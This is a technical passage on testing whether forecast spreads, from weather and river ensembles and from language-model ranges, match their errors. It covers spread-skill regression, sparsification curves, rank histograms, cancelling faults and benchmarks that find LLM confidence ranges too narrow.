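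But spread and error can be related even when the slope is near zero. Three of the five ensemble members started from analyses by the same US weather centre and gave very similar forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative, which removed two of these three, and recalculated the variance from the remaining members. The slope was then above zero on most days.

### Noisy spreads flatten the relationship

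A small ensemble can fail both the binned test and the regression even if its members come from the correct distribution. Suppose that, instead of stating a standard deviation, the informed forecaster gives five answers to each question, drawn from a normal distribution with the correct spread. The tester splits the questions into two halves by the standard deviation of the five answers. By chance, 8% of the hard questions get answers close enough together to fall in the low-spread half, and 8% of the easy questions fall in the high-spread half.

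| | Error expected from the spread | Actual error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-spread half | 1.03 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| High-spread half | 3.31 | 3.17 | 1.04 |

The ratio over all questions is still 1, but sorting by the noisy estimates puts too many underestimates of the true spread in the low-spread half and too many overestimates in the high-spread half.

The regression suffers in the same way. Let $v$ be the true variance for a question and $V$ the variance of $v$ across questions. For normally distributed answers, the noise in $S^2$ multiplies the slope by

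$$\frac{V}{V + \frac{2}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}.$$

For the informed forecaster this factor is 0.44 with five answers and 0.79 with 20.

Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues measured the effect in *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, using simulations of 100,000 forecasts sorted into bins of 1,000. Two perfect ensembles of 20 members had slopes of 0.71 and 0.72 instead of 1. The formula above gives 0.70 for their set-up. The bin averages still lay close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ of about 0.94, so a good fit did not guarantee a correct slope. Only ensembles of more than 200 members had slopes close to the true value. In earlier work on real wind forecasts, Kolczynski and colleagues had found a slope of 0.50, and the same effect may explain some of that shortfall.

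Whether the flattening counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A user who sees five closely matching answers faces an average error of 1.40 and should plan for it. A researcher who wants to know whether the model's answers have the right distribution needs to remove the effect. One way is to collect ten answers, sort the questions by the spread of five of them, and compute the mean and spread from the other five. Chance agreement among the answers used for sorting then does not affect the test. Another way is to repeat the binned test treating one answer as the truth, which shows the curve that a perfect ensemble of that size would produce.

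A standard deviation written directly in the model's output has no sampling noise of this kind. If the figure changes at random each time the user asks, a flat line is the correct result for the reports users receive.

### Grouping by what was known beforehand

The tester has to form the groups from information available before the true value was known, such as the spread, the model's answer or the topic, because grouping by the true value makes even a perfect forecaster look faulty.

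Suppose a forecaster's answers vary across questions with a standard deviation of 4. The errors are independent of the answers and have a standard deviation of 3, and the forecaster always states a standard deviation of 3. The true values then have a standard deviation of 5. In any group of questions selected by their answers, the average error is zero and the root-mean-square error is 3, which matches the stated standard deviation.

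In the tenth of questions with the highest true values, the truth exceeds the answer by 3.2 on average, and the root-mean-square error is 4.0. In the tenth just below the median, the root-mean-square error is only 2.4. The forecaster appears biased and overconfident at the top and underconfident in the middle because a high true value usually comes with a high answer that was still too low, so selecting high true values also selects those errors.

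The same thing would happen if someone tested a language model only on questions about the ten busiest museums in a country. The effect is stronger if "hard" questions are defined as the ones the model got wrong, because every forecaster's spreads look too small on its worst mistakes. The labels "easy" and "hard" in the opening example therefore have to come from something fixed in advance.

### Sparsification curves and simple rivals

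If only the order matters, a sparsification curve tests it directly. The tester discards the questions with the largest spread, a few percent at a time, and recalculates the root-mean-square error of those that remain. The faster the error falls, the better the spread identifies bad answers. For comparison, an "oracle" curve discards the questions with the largest actual errors. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), for which 0 would be perfect:

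$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \bigl(E_{\text{spread}}(\phi) - E_{\text{oracle}}(\phi)\bigr)\,d\phi,$$

where $E(\phi)$ is the error when a fraction $\phi$ of the questions remains, usually divided by the error on the full set.

The informed forecaster cannot reach 0. Discarding the half of the questions with a spread of 3 leaves an error of 1, or 45% of the original 2.24. The oracle would leave 26%, because it uses the errors themselves. As with the correlation, the realistic target is the value that a reliable forecaster would get on the same questions. The curve also doesn't measure the size of the spreads, so multiplying every spread by ten would leave it unchanged.

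A good ranking may not require an ensemble. Roulston compared the spread with two predictors that take little compute: the average error at the same place over the previous 30 forecasts, and the steepness of the forecast field around that place. The table gives the percentage of the variation in absolute error that each predictor explained for forecasts four days ahead.

| | Spread | Past error | Past error and steepness | All three |
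|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500-hectopascal level | 18.4 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| Temperature near the ground | 14.7 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 20.7 |

For temperature, past error predicted forecast error almost as well as the spread of a 51-member ensemble did. Much of its success came from consistent differences in how hard places are to forecast. When Roulston looked only at changes over time at each place, past error explained 6.2% of the variation in error and the spread explained 10.8%.

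Hopson and colleagues made a similar comparison for Brahmaputra rainfall, testing the ensemble spread against a simple statistical model that predicts the expected error only from the forecast amount of rain. The model's expected error correlated more strongly with the actual error than the ensemble spread did. In the binned test, the model did slightly better than the ensemble at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones.

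Spread can also correlate with error without improving the forecast. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* reports a correlation that held in both halves of a temperature data set, but forecasts that used the spread were no better than a simple regression that ignored it. *Five guidelines for the evaluation of site-specific medium range probabilistic temperature forecasts* accordingly recommends comparing an ensemble with the best forecast available without one, and measuring the improvement in skill instead of a correlation.

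The size of a language model's answer is the most obvious alternative to spread as a predictor of error. An estimate in the millions usually has a larger error and a larger spread than an estimate in the dozens. On a mixed set of questions, spread and error will therefore correlate strongly even if the model always reports 10% of its answer as the standard deviation. To be useful, the spread has to predict error better than the size of the answer alone does.

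### River forecasts with the right order and the wrong size

*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, a study of river flow, shows that spread can rank forecasts correctly by error yet differ greatly from the size of the error. Gallant and Wilson trained the same neural network ten times on data from 1980 to 2005 for 269 river catchments in western Canada, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training data. They tested the ten versions on almost 880,000 daily forecasts for 2013 to 2022.

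The spread ranked the forecasts very well. Its AUSE was 0.071, while a random order would score above 0.8. The table shows the percentage of the original error that remained after discarding some of the forecasts.

| Share discarded | Ranked by spread | Ranked by predicted flow | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 35 | 14 |
| 20% | 18 | 22 | 8 |
| 50% | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Predicted flow did almost as well as the spread. Errors are far larger on days of high flow, so any measure that identifies those days will rank the forecasts well. A single network could have identified them without the other nine. The spread had a somewhat larger advantage among the 10% of days with the highest observed flows. Using the spread to discard half of those days reduced the error to 28%, compared with 35% using predicted flow.

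The spread was much too small. Across ten groups ordered by predicted flow, the under-dispersion factor (error divided by spread) rose from 2.1 in the lowest group to 4.3 in the highest. No catchment had a spread as large as its errors. Catchments where the spread ranked the errors well did not have a more accurate spread size. In the tenth of catchments with the best AUSE, the errors were typically 3.5 times the spread, compared with 2.5 times in the tenth with the worst.

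Multiplying all the spreads by a constant would not solve the problem. Gallant and Wilson plotted error against spread on logarithmic scales, leaving out the highest group, and found a slope of 1.30 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.41). If error grew in proportion to spread, the slope would be 1. At 1.30, the ratio of error to spread doubles whenever the spread grows tenfold, so a constant that fits small spreads is too low for large ones.

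The study also shows the effect of grouping by outcome on real data. When the data were grouped by observed flow, errors were about twice the spread in each of the nine lower groups but 5.8 times the spread in the highest, where the network underestimated flow by an average of 1.3 mm a day. When the data were grouped by predicted flow, errors in the highest group were 4.3 times the spread, and the average underestimate was only 0.25 mm a day.

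On the 603 days when a river exceeded its highest flow from 1980 to 2005, the errors were 18 times the spread. This figure needs caution because Gallant and Wilson selected the days by observed flow and did not report the ratio for days selected by predicted flow. They subtracted the group's average error, which removes the bias that the selection creates but not all of its other effects.

A factor above 1 is unsurprising because Gallant and Wilson trained each network to predict a single value, so the disagreement between networks reflects only the randomness of training. It leaves out errors in the weather data that all ten networks share, errors in the flow measurements, and the unpredictability of the river itself. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on the factor's growth than on its level. Measurement errors for high flows are generally within 10% to 20%, which they consider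 too small to explain that growth.

### When the order is enough

A user with a fixed amount of time for checking needs only the order of the spreads. Someone who can verify 50 of a model's 500 answers should check the 50 with the largest spread, and these are the same 50 even if every spread is half the right size. But if the list combines answers from two models and only one of them understates its spread, that model's doubtful answers will rank too low.

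The size of the spread matters when the user has to turn it into a margin or a probability, as in the design of a flood barrier. If errors are normal and the water should exceed the barrier in only 5% of cases, the engineer sets its height 1.645 standard deviations above the forecast. A spread half the right size would raise the risk to about 20%, and a spread a quarter of the right size would raise it to 34%. Size also matters in deciding whether to check an answer, if checking is worthwhile only above a certain probability of a large error.

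*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that a calibrated forecaster may still not help users pick out doubtful cases. A forecaster is calibrated if, whenever it states a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution on average over those occasions. A user who sees only the stated distribution does best by acting as if it were true. But a forecaster that ignores all the evidence and always states the overall distribution of outcomes is also calibrated, even though it gives the same forecast for doubtful cases as for any others.

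The best measure of spread also depends on how the user judges success. Grimit and Mass divided the possible outcomes into ten equally likely categories and counted a forecast as a success if its category was correct. In their simulation with 50 members, the share of members in the most popular category predicted success better than the variance did, improving the score by 10% instead of 2.5%. The variance was the better predictor of the size of the error. A user who needs a language model to choose the right category, such as a product's price band, might therefore learn more by counting matching answers than by calculating the standard deviation of the answers.

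Where past outcomes exist, a user can often estimate the size of a forecast's error even if spread only ranks forecasts by error. The binned test lists the typical error at each level of spread, so a new forecast can be assigned the error of the bin it falls into. Grimit and Mass tried this with a perfect simulated ensemble and kept about half of the improvement in CRPS from the full ensemble. Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that varies with flow. Both methods need past errors from similar cases, which don't exist for a river above its highest recorded level.

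## Rank histograms and errors that cancel out

The spread-skill ratio and the binned test use only the spread and the size of the error in each case. A rank histogram records where the true value falls among the sorted answers, so it also shows whether the answers tend to be too high or too low. A reliable forecaster produces a flat histogram, but the histogram can also be flat when every forecast is wrong, and some faults show up in neither the histogram nor the ratio.

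### Building the histogram

The five museum answers, in thousands of visitors, are 390, 400, 430, 430 and 450. The true value can fall in six places: below all the answers, in one of the four gaps between them, or above them all. The museum's count of 480 is above all five, so its rank is 6. The tester finds the rank for every question and counts how often each rank occurs. If the true value is distributed like one more answer from the model, each rank has a probability of one in six, and 600 questions should put about 100 true values at each rank. A third of the true values should therefore lie outside the range of the five answers, even if the model is perfectly reliable.

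If the museum had counted exactly 430,000 visitors, the truth would tie with two of the answers and could take rank 3, 4 or 5. The usual solution is to choose one of these ranks at random. The Python package `scores` instead adds a third of a count to each, according to its tutorial *Rank Histogram*.

A fixed rule for ranking ties can distort the histogram. Walt and colleagues count the members strictly below the truth, which puts a tied truth at the bottom of the tie. Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, also count the members equal to the truth, which puts it at the top. The choice of rule hardly matters for temperatures with many decimals, but a language model may give the same round number every time. If it correctly answers 400,000 five times, the truth has rank 1 under the first rule and rank 6 under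 the second. With enough such questions, either rule would make a model with perfect answers look biased.

Random tie-breaking does not help when the answers are round numbers and the answer key is exact. If all five answers are 400,000 and the true count is 403,217, there is no tie and the truth has rank 6. The tester should first round the count to the same precision as the answers.

### What the shapes mean

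The scores tutorial simulates 100,000 forecasts with ten members each. The true values have a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that changes from case to case. Each of the 11 ranks should hold 9.1% of the true values.

| Forecaster | Shape | Truths at lowest rank | Truths at highest rank | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | flat | 9.1% | 9.2% | 0.565 |
| 0.3 too high | slopes down | 14.1% | 5.5% | 0.589 |
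| 0.3 too low | slopes up | 5.5% | 14.3% | 0.590 |
| Spread 1.3 times too large | dome | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.576 |
| Spread 1.3 times too small | U | 14.0% | 14.0% | 0.573 |
| Same overall distribution every time | flat | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.801 |

The last forecaster ignores all information about the individual case. Its histogram is flat, but its CRPS is far worse than that of the four forecasters with visible faults.

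For a stated distribution, the PIT value $F(y)$ replaces the rank. It is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the true value. The museum's stated range, treated as a normal distribution, has a PIT value of about 0.85 for the count of 480,000. If the forecasts are reliable, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their histogram can be read in the same way as a rank histogram. The coverage of the 80% ranges is the share of PIT values between 0.1 and 0.9, and the histogram also shows whether the misses are mostly on one side. If a model states only its 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles, the tester can count the true values in the six intervals these define, which should hold 10%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% of them.

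Repeated answers should keep the rank histogram. Treating five answers as a complete distribution would give the truth no chance of lying outside them.

### Testing for flatness

Chance makes even a reliable forecaster's histogram uneven. Pearson's chi-squared test measures the unevenness. For $N$ questions and $K$ possible ranks, with $N_k$ true values at rank $k$, the statistic is

$$t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(N_k - N/K)^2}{N/K}.$$

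If the forecasts are reliable and the cases independent, $t$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. Suppose 120 questions with five answers each give counts of 30, 18, 14, 13, 17 and 28. The expected count is 20 at each rank, so $t$ is 13.1. A reliable model would reach that value about 2% of the time.

The same six counts in any other order would also give 13.1, because the statistic doesn't depend on the order of the ranks. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, describes how to test for particular shapes using "contrasts", sets of weights that add up to zero. For a U shape over six ranks, suitable weights are 5, −1, −4, −4, −1 and 5. Multiplying each count's excess over 20 by its weight and summing gives 147. The square of 147, divided by 20 times the sum of the squared weights, is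 12.9. The U shape therefore accounts for nearly all of the 13.1, and chance would produce a U or dome this strong only about three times in 10,000. The tester has to choose the shape before seeing the counts.

Dependent cases are a more serious problem. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, simulated reliable forecasts in which each case resembled the one before. One histogram had a pronounced slope, which would normally suggest bias, but 20 repetitions showed it was due to chance. Daily forecasts for five days ahead have this problem because they overlap. Bröcker proves that a reliable forecaster's ranks are independent once they are at least one lead time apart, and uses this to correct the test.

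Several questions for a language model may concern the same museum or come from the same source. Suppose the 120 questions are really 40 questions, each in three wordings that always lead to the same rank. The statistic is then three times as large as it should be, and a test meant to reject a reliable model 5% of the time would reject it about 60% of the time. For real forecasts, Marzban and colleagues resample whole seasons instead of single days to see how much each bar varies by chance. A tester could likewise resample whole topics or sources.

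### A flat histogram from wrong forecasts

Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) showed that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give a version with specific distributions. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and for each one the forecaster picks one of three faulty forecasts at random. The first has a mean 0.5 too high, the second has a mean 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3.

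| Forecasts | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5 too high | 21.7% | 17.7% | 3.7% |
| Mean 0.5 too low | 3.7% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| Standard deviation 1.3 | 4.8% | 25.8% | 4.8% |
| All three together | 10.1% | 20.4% | 10.1% |
| Reliable forecaster | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The opposite slopes of the first two groups cancel, leaving a shallow U that the dome of the third group fills in. The share of PIT values below any level differs from the correct share by at most 0.32 percentage points. The spread-skill ratio is 1.03, so it doesn't reveal the errors either. A language model that overestimates museum attendance, underestimates theatre attendance and gives overly wide ranges for concert attendance could pass both tests.

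The first two groups alone would give a U-shaped histogram, with 12.7% of the PIT values in each outer tenth, even though every standard deviation is correct. A U shape can therefore come from biases that differ between groups as well as from too little spread. Noise in the answer key has a similar effect, because it moves true values out of the middle of the ensemble. If testers know the size of the noise, they can remove this effect by adding random noise of the same size to every answer in the ensemble before ranking. Bröcker and Bouallègue do something similar for temperature forecasts, because a thermometer measures one point while the forecast describes an area about 18 km across.

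### When the answers are too extreme or too cautious

Hamill's example needs groups with different faults, but Dirkson and Buehner show that a single fault present in every forecast can also go undetected. Their analysis uses the climatology of the forecasts and of the truth, meaning the distribution of each over all test cases. For a language model, the cases are questions.

If the answers to a question are exchangeable with the true value $Y$, three conditions hold for any two answers $X_i$ and $X_j$.

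1. Answers and true values have the same mean across questions: $\mu_x = \mu_y$.
2. They have the same variance across questions: $\sigma_x^2 = \sigma_y^2$.
3. Two answers vary together as much as an answer and the truth do: $\text{Cov}(X_i,X_j) = \text{Cov}(X_i,Y)$.

These are "second-order" conditions because they involve only means, variances and covariances. Write $\Delta\mu$, $\Delta\sigma^2$ and $\Delta\Sigma$ for the left side minus the right side in each condition. Let $\delta$ be the average variance of the answers, corrected for ensemble size, minus the mean squared error, so that $\delta$ should be zero by the spread-error equation. The variance of the answers to one question has an expected value of $\sigma_x^2 - \text{Cov}(X_i,X_j)$. Expanding the squared error in the same terms gives

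$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = -(\Delta\mu)^2 + \Delta\sigma^2 - 2\,\Delta\Sigma.$$

This is zero when all three conditions hold, but also whenever faults cancel out. In Dirkson and Buehner's first experiment, a bias of −0.3 contributes −0.09, and an excess variance of 0.09 offsets it exactly. Spread then matches error, but the rank histogram still has a slope and a dome that reveal the problem.

The second and third experiments have no bias, and their histograms are also flat. Each uses 100,000 simulated forecasts with 50 members. The last three rows of the table follow from the variances and covariances above them.

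| | Experiment 2: too extreme | Experiment 3: too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the answers across questions | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Variance of the true values | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Covariance of two answers | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Covariance of an answer and the truth | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| $\Delta\sigma^2$ | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| $2\,\Delta\Sigma$ | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Spread, and error of the ensemble mean | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Average truth when the ensemble mean is 1 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
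| Error after rescaling the ensemble mean | 0.15 | 0.16 |

In experiment 2, when the ensemble mean is 2, the truth averages about 1.1, and only about seven of the 50 members lie below it. When the mean is −2, only about seven lie above the truth. When the mean is near zero, the truth is almost always close to the middle of the ensemble. Over all cases combined, the errors are normally distributed with a variance that matches the spread, so the histogram is flat. Yet multiplying every ensemble mean by 0.54 would reduce the error from 0.84 to 0.15. The spread is the right size on average for the uncorrected answers, but most of the error it describes can be predicted from the answers themselves.

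The consequences are greatest for extreme values. In experiment 2, 21% of the members exceed a threshold that 5% of the true values exceed. In experiment 3, only 1.7% of the members exceed it. Dirkson and Buehner detect the fault with a reliability diagram, which compares the forecast probability of an event with how often the event occurs.

They also varied the ratio of the two climatological standard deviations from 0.25 to 4 and found a curve of faulty combinations for which the spread-error difference, the chi-squared statistic and the reliability part of the CRPS all showed no fault. The spread-error result follows from algebra and holds for any distribution, but the flat histogram depends on the answers and truths being jointly normal.

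The same cancellation occurred in Canada's operational ensemble. Dirkson and Buehner examined two months of its 20-member, five-day temperature forecasts. Over much of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied more from day to day than the actual temperatures did. But the covariance term offset the excess, and the rank histogram was roughly flat after bias was removed. The ensemble still gave too high a probability to the hottest 5% of temperatures. This example covers one region in one summer, so it shows that the fault can occur in practice but not how common it is.

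### When adding spread is the wrong correction

Dirkson and Buehner reuse a simulated example from Marzban and colleagues in which the members vary twice as much across cases as the truth does. The correlation is 0.9 both between two members and between a member and the truth. The histogram is U-shaped and the spread is 0.6 against an error of 1.0, so the ensemble looks under-dispersed and seems to need more spread. The table compares two ways of correcting it.

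| | Original | Every member halved | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Error of the ensemble mean | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Rank histogram | U | flat | flat |
| Variance across cases (truth: 1) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Both corrections pass the usual tests, but halving the members gives a reliable forecast with less than a third of the error. Adding noise doesn't change the error and makes the members even more extreme. A developer could make the same mistake by raising a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

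Dirkson and Buehner conclude that a spread larger than the error does generally call for less spread. A spread smaller than the error has no such fixed meaning unless the variance across cases is right. They therefore propose checking the three conditions separately, with statistics that they call the mean-variance-predictability decomposition:

$$\Delta\mu = \bar{x} - \bar{y}, \qquad \Delta\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left[s_x^2 - (s_y^2 - \sigma_o^2)\right], \qquad \Delta\rho = \frac{C_{xx}}{s_x^2} - \frac{C_{xy}}{s_x\sqrt{s_y^2-\sigma_o^2}}.$$

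Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the answers and of the answer key over all $N$ questions. $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances across questions (with divisor $N$), and $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance of the noise in the key. $C_{xx}$ is the average covariance between two answers, and $C_{xy}$ is the average covariance between an answer and the key. The last statistic compares how well one answer predicts another with how well it predicts the truth. A positive value means the answers agree with each other more than their agreement with the truth justifies.

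In the example above, the variance bias is 3 and the other statistics are zero, which points to the right correction. Adding noise raises the variance bias to 3.6 and lowers $\Delta\rho$ to −0.06, so two statistics now indicate a problem. Experiments 2 and 3 also fail both checks. Hamill's forecaster fails as well, because its forecasts imply a variance of 2.4 across cases, while the true value is 2.

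The three statistics describe reliability completely only when the data are jointly normal, and errors in different groups of questions can still cancel out. A model that is too extreme about museums and too cautious about theatres might pass all three checks when the questions are combined. The tester therefore has to calculate the statistics separately for each kind of question, as with the reliability budget.

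Comparing whole distributions can reveal more than comparing variances. Marzban and colleagues plot the quantiles of the forecasts against those of the observations. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) pool the simulated values for all months at each location and compute PIT values from the combined distribution. If the distributions match, the variance of these values is 1/12, and a larger variance means the simulations vary too little. Their ensemble of AI climate models varied somewhat too little in temperature, while the ensemble of conventional models varied too much, by a larger margin. But matching overall distributions are weak evidence on their own. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who reverses the sign of the correct mean every time and still matches the overall distribution perfectly.

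### Climatology for questions in different units

Ranks and PIT values don't depend on units, so a tester can combine questions about visitors, kilograms and years in one histogram. But the three statistics and the spread-skill ratio need a common scale.

The simplest solution is to use questions about one kind of quantity, on a logarithmic scale if its values vary widely. Suppose the museums in a test typically have 100,000 visitors a year and the model has the fault from experiment 2 on a logarithmic scale. Museums that it estimates at 1,000,000 visitors would then typically have about 350,000, and those it estimates at 10,000 would typically have about 29,000. With the fault from experiment 3, museums that it estimates at 300,000 would typically have about 460,000.

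When the questions cover different kinds of quantity, the tester could subtract a typical value for each kind and divide by its typical variation, taking both from data outside the test. An answer is then extreme if it is far from what is usual for its kind. This requires a meaningful reference group, such as museums of a similar size, and a question about the mass of the Moon has no obvious one. The results also depend on which questions are chosen. Adding very large and very small museums would increase the variance of the true values and bring both correlations closer to 1.

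### Splitting the histogram

Separate histograms for different kinds of forecast can reveal faults that cancel out in the combined histogram. In experiment 2, the histogram would slope down for questions with high ensemble means, slope up for those with low means, and form a dome for those in the middle. For Hamill's forecaster, splitting by forecast mean reveals only part of the problem. The half with the higher means contains more of the forecasts that are 0.5 too high, so about 12% of its PIT values fall below 0.1 and 8% above 0.9. To see the full size of each fault, the tester would need to split by whatever distinguishes the three groups, such as the topic.

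Splitting questions by the answers alone can make a reliable ensemble appear unreliable, as Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012) showed in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*. Questions with a high ensemble mean include some whose answers all came out high by chance, without the truth being any higher. Suppose a reliable model gives five answers per question, and the correct mean varies across questions as much as the answers to one question do. In the half with the higher ensemble means, the model would appear to overestimate by about 0.15 standard deviations. With 50 answers, the effect would be about a tenth as large.

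Bröcker and Bouallègue avoid the problem by including the truth in the sorting. With five answers, the tester would sort the questions by the average of all six numbers. The truth has the same weight as each answer in this average, so its rank remains equally likely to take any value, whereas grouping by the truth alone would distort the result. The tester could also sort by something outside the ensemble, such as the topic of the question or an extra answer left out of the ranking.

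They tested five-day temperature forecasts at six European weather stations over four winters, with up to 361 cases per station. At Beauvais in France, the overall histogram looked flat, with a p-value of about 23%. When they split the cases into three groups by average temperature, the p-value fell to about 1%, and the forecasts appeared too low in warm conditions. Splitting by forecast wind speed instead gave no significant result, with a p-value of 15%. Since they tried two splits at each of six stations, a single p-value of 1% is only modest evidence of a fault.

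At Slatina in Romania, the overall histogram had the U shape of an under-dispersed ensemble. When Bröcker and Bouallègue split the cases by forecast wind speed, the forecasts were too low in light winds and slightly too high in stronger ones. Correcting those two biases would address a cause of the U shape that adding spread would only hide.

Each split leaves fewer cases per histogram. With five answers and three groups, the chi-squared test has 15 degrees of freedom, and an expected count of 20 at each rank requires 360 independent questions. Testing only for a slope and a U shape in each group reduces the degrees of freedom to six but misses other patterns.

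## Ranges and distributions that models state

The tests described so far need a spread, an error and, for the histogram, the position of the true value within the forecast distribution. A language model that answers with a range gives only two numbers, so the tester has to assume something about the distribution behind them. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have collected such ranges, most of which are too narrow. There is much weaker evidence on whether models give wider ranges where their errors are larger.

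### From a range to a spread and a PIT value

Suppose a range from $l$ to $u$ should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$. If the distribution is normal and the range leaves equal probability on both sides, the spread and the PIT value of a true value $y$ are

$$\sigma = \frac{u-l}{2z}, \qquad F(y) = \Phi\left(\frac{y-\frac{1}{2}(l+u)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $z$ is 1.28 for an 80% range, 1.64 for 90%, 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%.

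The normal distribution suits a narrow range better than one that spans a factor of ten. For example, a model that knows little about a museum might give an 80% range of 100,000 to 1,000,000 visitors. The table compares the normal assumption with a log-normal one, under which the logarithm of the number of visitors is normally distributed.

| | Normal | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 550,000 | 316,000 |
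| Standard deviation | 351,000 | 527,000 |
| Probability of a negative attendance | 6% | 0% |
| PIT value of a true count of 300,000 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

With a true count of 300,000, the model's estimate looks far too high under the first assumption and almost exactly right under the second. For quantities that are always positive, the tester can work with logarithms. The spread is then $(\ln u - \ln l)/2z$, and the error is the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value.

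Computing coverage doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and neither does counting the true values that fall between stated quantiles. If a model states a median and a 90% range that leaves 5% on each side, the four intervals they define should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. A stated mean and standard deviation are enough to compute the spread-skill ratio, but computing a PIT value from them still requires assuming a shape.

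In *OpenEstimate*, the model chooses a normal, log-normal or beta distribution and gives its parameters. This allows another kind of mistake, such as giving the parameters of a log-normal distribution in dollars instead of on a logarithmic scale. The prompt includes a warning that entering 30 for a value of 30 dollars would put the median at ten trillion dollars.

The conversion also assumes that the range matches its stated confidence level. The implied spread is the range's width divided by 3.29 for a 90% range and by 5.15 for a 99% range. If a model gives the same range whichever level the user requests, its apparent spread is 36% smaller at 99% than at 90%.

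### Ranges that ignore the level requested

*LLMs are Overconfident* introduces FermiEval, a benchmark of 500 training and 500 test questions from the Science Olympiad that ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a whole-number exponent of ten (13 for the pennies, meaning $10^{13}$), and models give the lower and upper ends of their ranges as exponents too. The main tests used small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

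Ranges meant to contain the truth 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time on average. The table gives GPT-4o mini's coverage for the ranges it wrote and for ranges the researchers built from the probabilities it assigned to the possible whole-number answers.

| Level requested | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
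| 99% | 64% | 90% |

With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of at most about two percentage points, so the results don't clearly show any rise in the coverage of the written ranges. Under a normal distribution, a 99% range would be 1.57 times as wide as a 90% range. Rounding to powers of ten doesn't explain the shortfall, because a well-calibrated model would have to choose a range with at least the requested probability, and usually slightly more. Errors in the approximate answer key could account for some of the misses.

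The second column suggests that GPT-4o mini's token probabilities contain uncertainty that its written ranges leave out. But at the 90% level the wider ranges had a worse interval score, 33.3 compared with 27.9, because the added width outweighed the reduction in penalties. At the two higher levels, the wider ranges scored better.

The paper proposes an explanation called the perception tunnel, in which the model acts on each occasion as if it had access to only a slice of its own distribution, containing a share $\beta$ of the probability. If the full distribution is reliable, a range at level $1-\alpha$ then covers the true value only $(1-\alpha)\beta$ of the time. With $\beta = 0.65$, the three levels would give 59%, 62% and 64%, which is close to the results for GPT-4o mini. These figures would also fit any model that habitually gives ranges of the same width, so they aren't specific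 evidence for the perception tunnel.

The theory suggests a remedy. If the slice starts at a random place each time, a user can request the range many times, then take the $\alpha/2$ quantile of the lower ends and the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile of the upper ends. Under the theory's assumptions, these quantiles converge to the ends of the correct range, whatever the size of the slice. The remedy fails if the model writes nearly the same range every time.

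Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, likewise found no correlation between the length of a range and the confidence level the prompt imposed. They suggest that the models either don't understand the concept of confidence or can't adjust their confidence on instruction.

### A standard deviation out of habit

A stated standard deviation can vary just as little from one question to the next. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict the correlation between two variables from descriptions of the variables and their data set. For each of 2,096 pairs, the model gave the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, which the researchers cut off at −1 and 1. The model stated a standard deviation of exactly 0.1 for 1,552 pairs (74%). Across all pairs,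 the 95% ranges from the resulting distributions contained the actual correlation only 49.1% of the time.

When the variable names in 50 pairs were replaced with random strings, GPT-4o predicted a correlation of zero for all 50 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of them. For those 46, it thus gave about 95% probability to correlations between −0.2 and 0.2, although it had no information about the variables.

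Gong and Castro Fernandez suggest that the model is reporting sampling error. If two normally distributed variables are unrelated, the correlation measured in a sample of $n$ cases has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.1 for a sample of about 100. The model would then be describing how much the measured correlation varies from sample to sample, which is not the question it was asked. To prevent a similar confusion, the prompt in *OpenEstimate* tells the model to express its uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals.

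A tester should therefore look at the distribution of the stated spreads before relating them to errors. If three-quarters of the spreads are identical, no test can use them to rank the questions in that group. The correlation between spread and error then depends entirely on the remaining quarter and on the difference between the two groups.

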